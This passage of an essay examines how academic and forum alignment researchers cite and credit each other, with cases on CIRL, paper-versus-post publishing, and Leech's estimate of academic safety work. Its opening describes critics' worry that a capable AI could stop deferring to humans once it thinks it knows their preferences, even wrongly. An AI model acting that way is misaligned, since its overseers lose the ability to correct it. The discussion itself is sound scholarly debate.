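Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot considers an action 60 percent likely to benefit its owner by 10 units and 40 percent likely to harm the owner by 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first lets the owner, who knows which is true, stop the action if it is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. But a robot that was certain which was true would gain nothing by waiting. Forum critics argued that a very capable system would eventually learn all it could about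 human preferences and then stop deferring to people, even if it had reached the wrong conclusion. They called this the problem of fully updated deference.

Hadfield-Menell said he had meant CIRL as a mathematical language for describing and comparing alignment problems, not as a solution to them. For about ten years, he said, people from the LessWrong community had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to convince him that CIRL didn't solve alignment, and few believed him when he replied that he had never claimed it did. He said other academics had no trouble understanding the idea.

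Habryka answered that LessWrong had discussed CIRL in more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought people were mostly responding to Russell, who was much better known and had promoted CIRL as an approach to building safe AI. He added that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own view on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell replied that he had stayed away because he expected a hostile reception, and that he had explained the idea to many forum members in person.

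They also disagreed about what a critic should read. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge a paper by the claims and evidence in it, as reviewers try to do when they don't know who wrote it. Habryka said he would use everything available, including talks, popular books and what co-authors said elsewhere, and thought that academics did the same in practice. A co-author's book can help a reader understand why a framework matters, but a critic shouldn't attribute the book's claims to the paper.

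Hadfield-Menell's best evidence was a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey. In the introduction, Carey presented the study of robots with mistaken models of human preferences as an extension of earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli. But Hadfield-Menell and Milli had already studied such robots in that paper. Russell's public statements can't explain this error, because Carey cited the 2017 paper and described it incorrectly.

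Chan, a former doctoral student at the same Berkeley research center, agreed partly with both Hadfield-Menell and Habryka. Chan shared Hadfield-Menell's reading of CIRL and thought that LessWrong had engaged with the idea a lot, but not very well or charitably, and that the typical commenter probably hadn't read the paper. But Chan also said that many people at the Berkeley center had misunderstood CIRL, and that academic reviewers were worse. Reviewers had rejected a paper that used CIRL as a framework because they judged the paper as if it proposed a new algorithm. Chan agreed with Habryka that Russell had presented the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't posted his version.

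Chan had heard that version in person in about 2017 and never wrote it up. Chan thought that spending about 25 hours applying CIRL to proposals forum readers already cared about might have improved the discussion considerably. Habryka later conceded that Hadfield-Menell's intended use of CIRL had received little attention and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake, but he still thought the paper alone didn't make that use clear.

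The number of posts supports Habryka's claim that the forum didn't ignore CIRL, but it doesn't show that the posts described CIRL correctly. The misunderstanding may also affect later citations. Hadfield-Menell said such experiences influenced how much he cited LessWrong and whether he recommended it to his students.

### Papers or posts

David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, has urged people outside universities to publish their alignment research at machine learning conferences. Krueger says they replied that everyone they wanted to reach was already working with them. Krueger objected that this left out people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise.

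One commenter who writes for both journals and forums said that writing reviewed papers requires clearer thinking. Without review, authors may believe they are making progress when someone else has already done the work or their argument is incomplete, problems a reviewer would quickly notice. Another commenter argued that people who post only on LessWrong get fewer citations and less recognition, and risk having others take their ideas.

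Krueger suggested more cynically that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since anyone interested in their topic has to come and talk to them. A commenter thought it more likely that researchers don't publish because formatting a paper and dealing with reviewers is boring. Forum posts are free to read, while many journals charge for access.

The main argument against publishing is that it takes time from research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that turning a post into a paper takes 100 hours. The paper is worth 60 hours to its author and another 150 to researchers who would never have found the post. The author loses 40 hours by writing it, but everyone together gains 110. Some commenters therefore thought that authors publish too little when they consider only their own interests. But if the author could have spent those 100 hours on research worth 300 hours to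 the field, leaving the post as it was would have been better. The two sides disagree largely about how valuable that other research would be.

Academic incentives can also misdirect researchers. Critics in the same discussion complained that academics choose fashionable topics, divide one result among several papers and exaggerate its originality. Reviewers reward claims that an author can defend, which aren't always the most important ones. Wentworth explained his own approach by saying he wanted to find the right answers first and make them defensible later.

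Forum comments are faster than formal review, and other readers can learn from them. One forum writer who works on neuroscience reported that when he contacted the author of a paper he had read closely, he sometimes learned that perhaps only the referees and the author's close collaborators had read it that carefully before him. He reached many neuroscientists without publishing papers, but another commenter considered him unusually proactive.

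A preprint avoids the wait for referees but still takes some work. Preprint server moderators may reject a post that doesn't look like a research article, and a preprint doesn't guarantee careful feedback.

The founders of the planned alignment journal want to combine the two systems. According to *An Alignment Journal*, forum feedback is very uneven, and only the most popular posts get deep expert review. In 2026, the founders planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public abstract covering the paper's weaknesses and its relationship to earlier work. This might address Chan's complaint, since someone other than the author would have to describe the earlier work. In a trial at a 2025 conference, the organizers offered one reviewer of each accepted paper an extra $100 to write such an abstract, and saw little conflict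 between reviewers and authors.

The communities also write differently. One reader thought the first announcement of *An Alignment Journal* addressed LessWrong rather than researchers in general, and pointed to phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". A founder replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

### How much academics contribute

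Forum writers have less reason to search the academic literature if they believe that academics do little to make AI safe. In 2020 Gavin Leech argued that this belief was wrong. He compared academic research with what he called "EA safety", the work of people and organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. For this comparison, he included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI in EA safety.

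Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Most weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe, but some of their research might help anyway. For instance, work on making image classifiers robust to noise improves their performance and also makes them safer. Leech calculated the relevant share of academic research as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability research that also helps make current systems safer, and SL is the fraction of research on the safety of current systems that will help with much more advanced systems.

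None of these values is known. If, for example, C is 90 percent, CS 5 percent, S 2 percent and SL 10 percent, the relevant share is 0.65 percent, or 585 of 90,000 researchers. Leech assumed that such indirect work was 80 percent less effective than research aimed directly at advanced AI, so these 585 would be equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers. By comparison, Leech knew of only 37 full-time researchers among the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018.

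The result depends heavily on how much research is discounted for being done without the right purpose. One commenter thought the discount might be as low as 10 percent or as high as 98 percent. In this example, the academic contribution would be equivalent to anywhere from 527 dedicated researchers down to 12.

Buck Shlegeris, who later led Redwood Research, gave Leech's estimate of the relative contributions about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably required focused attention, and that EA safety produced about 70 percent of the value. He added that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and that two recent ones from EA safety seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he happened to come across. Another commenter objected that most academic AI research speeds up capabilities at least as much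 as safety, so its net contribution could be small even if parts of it are useful.

Leech later wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. The seven pairs partly support both sides. Academics had often published the shared part of an idea without thinking about alignment, as Leech would expect, but forum writers were usually the ones who applied it to very capable systems.

Leech's categories also affect who gets the credit. He estimated that perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities, and counted it as EA rather than academic. Someone who counted by employer would credit it to academia.

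### Four ways credit goes wrong

Writers can fail to credit earlier work because they don't know it exists. This probably happened when Wentworth proposed that different systems learn similar abstractions without citing the machine learning research on convergence. That research used other terms, such as "convergent learning", so a search for work on abstraction could easily have missed it.

Authors may also know of a post but not consider it a proper source. This is hard to prove because authors rarely explain why they left something out. The closest case among the pairs is Wentworth's post on the good regulator theorem. Richens and his co-authors cited it for its criticism of the 1970 theorem but didn't discuss the post's repaired version. They may have doubted a proof that no referee had checked, or considered the result too different from theirs.

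A correct citation can still mislead readers if the authors borrow a term but leave out part of its meaning. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, credited Hubinger and colleagues for "mesa-optimizer" but mostly left out the danger of a wrong objective. Readers who know only the newer papers could think that Hubinger and colleagues had mainly predicted a mechanism for in-context learning, and those who know only the forum warning could think that the experiments had confirmed it.

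Finally, a community can claim a result that someone else produced. The alignment review that listed the Platonic representation paper among the outputs of natural abstractions research gave this impression, perhaps unintentionally. Listing the paper as related work from another field would have been just as useful to readers without giving that impression.
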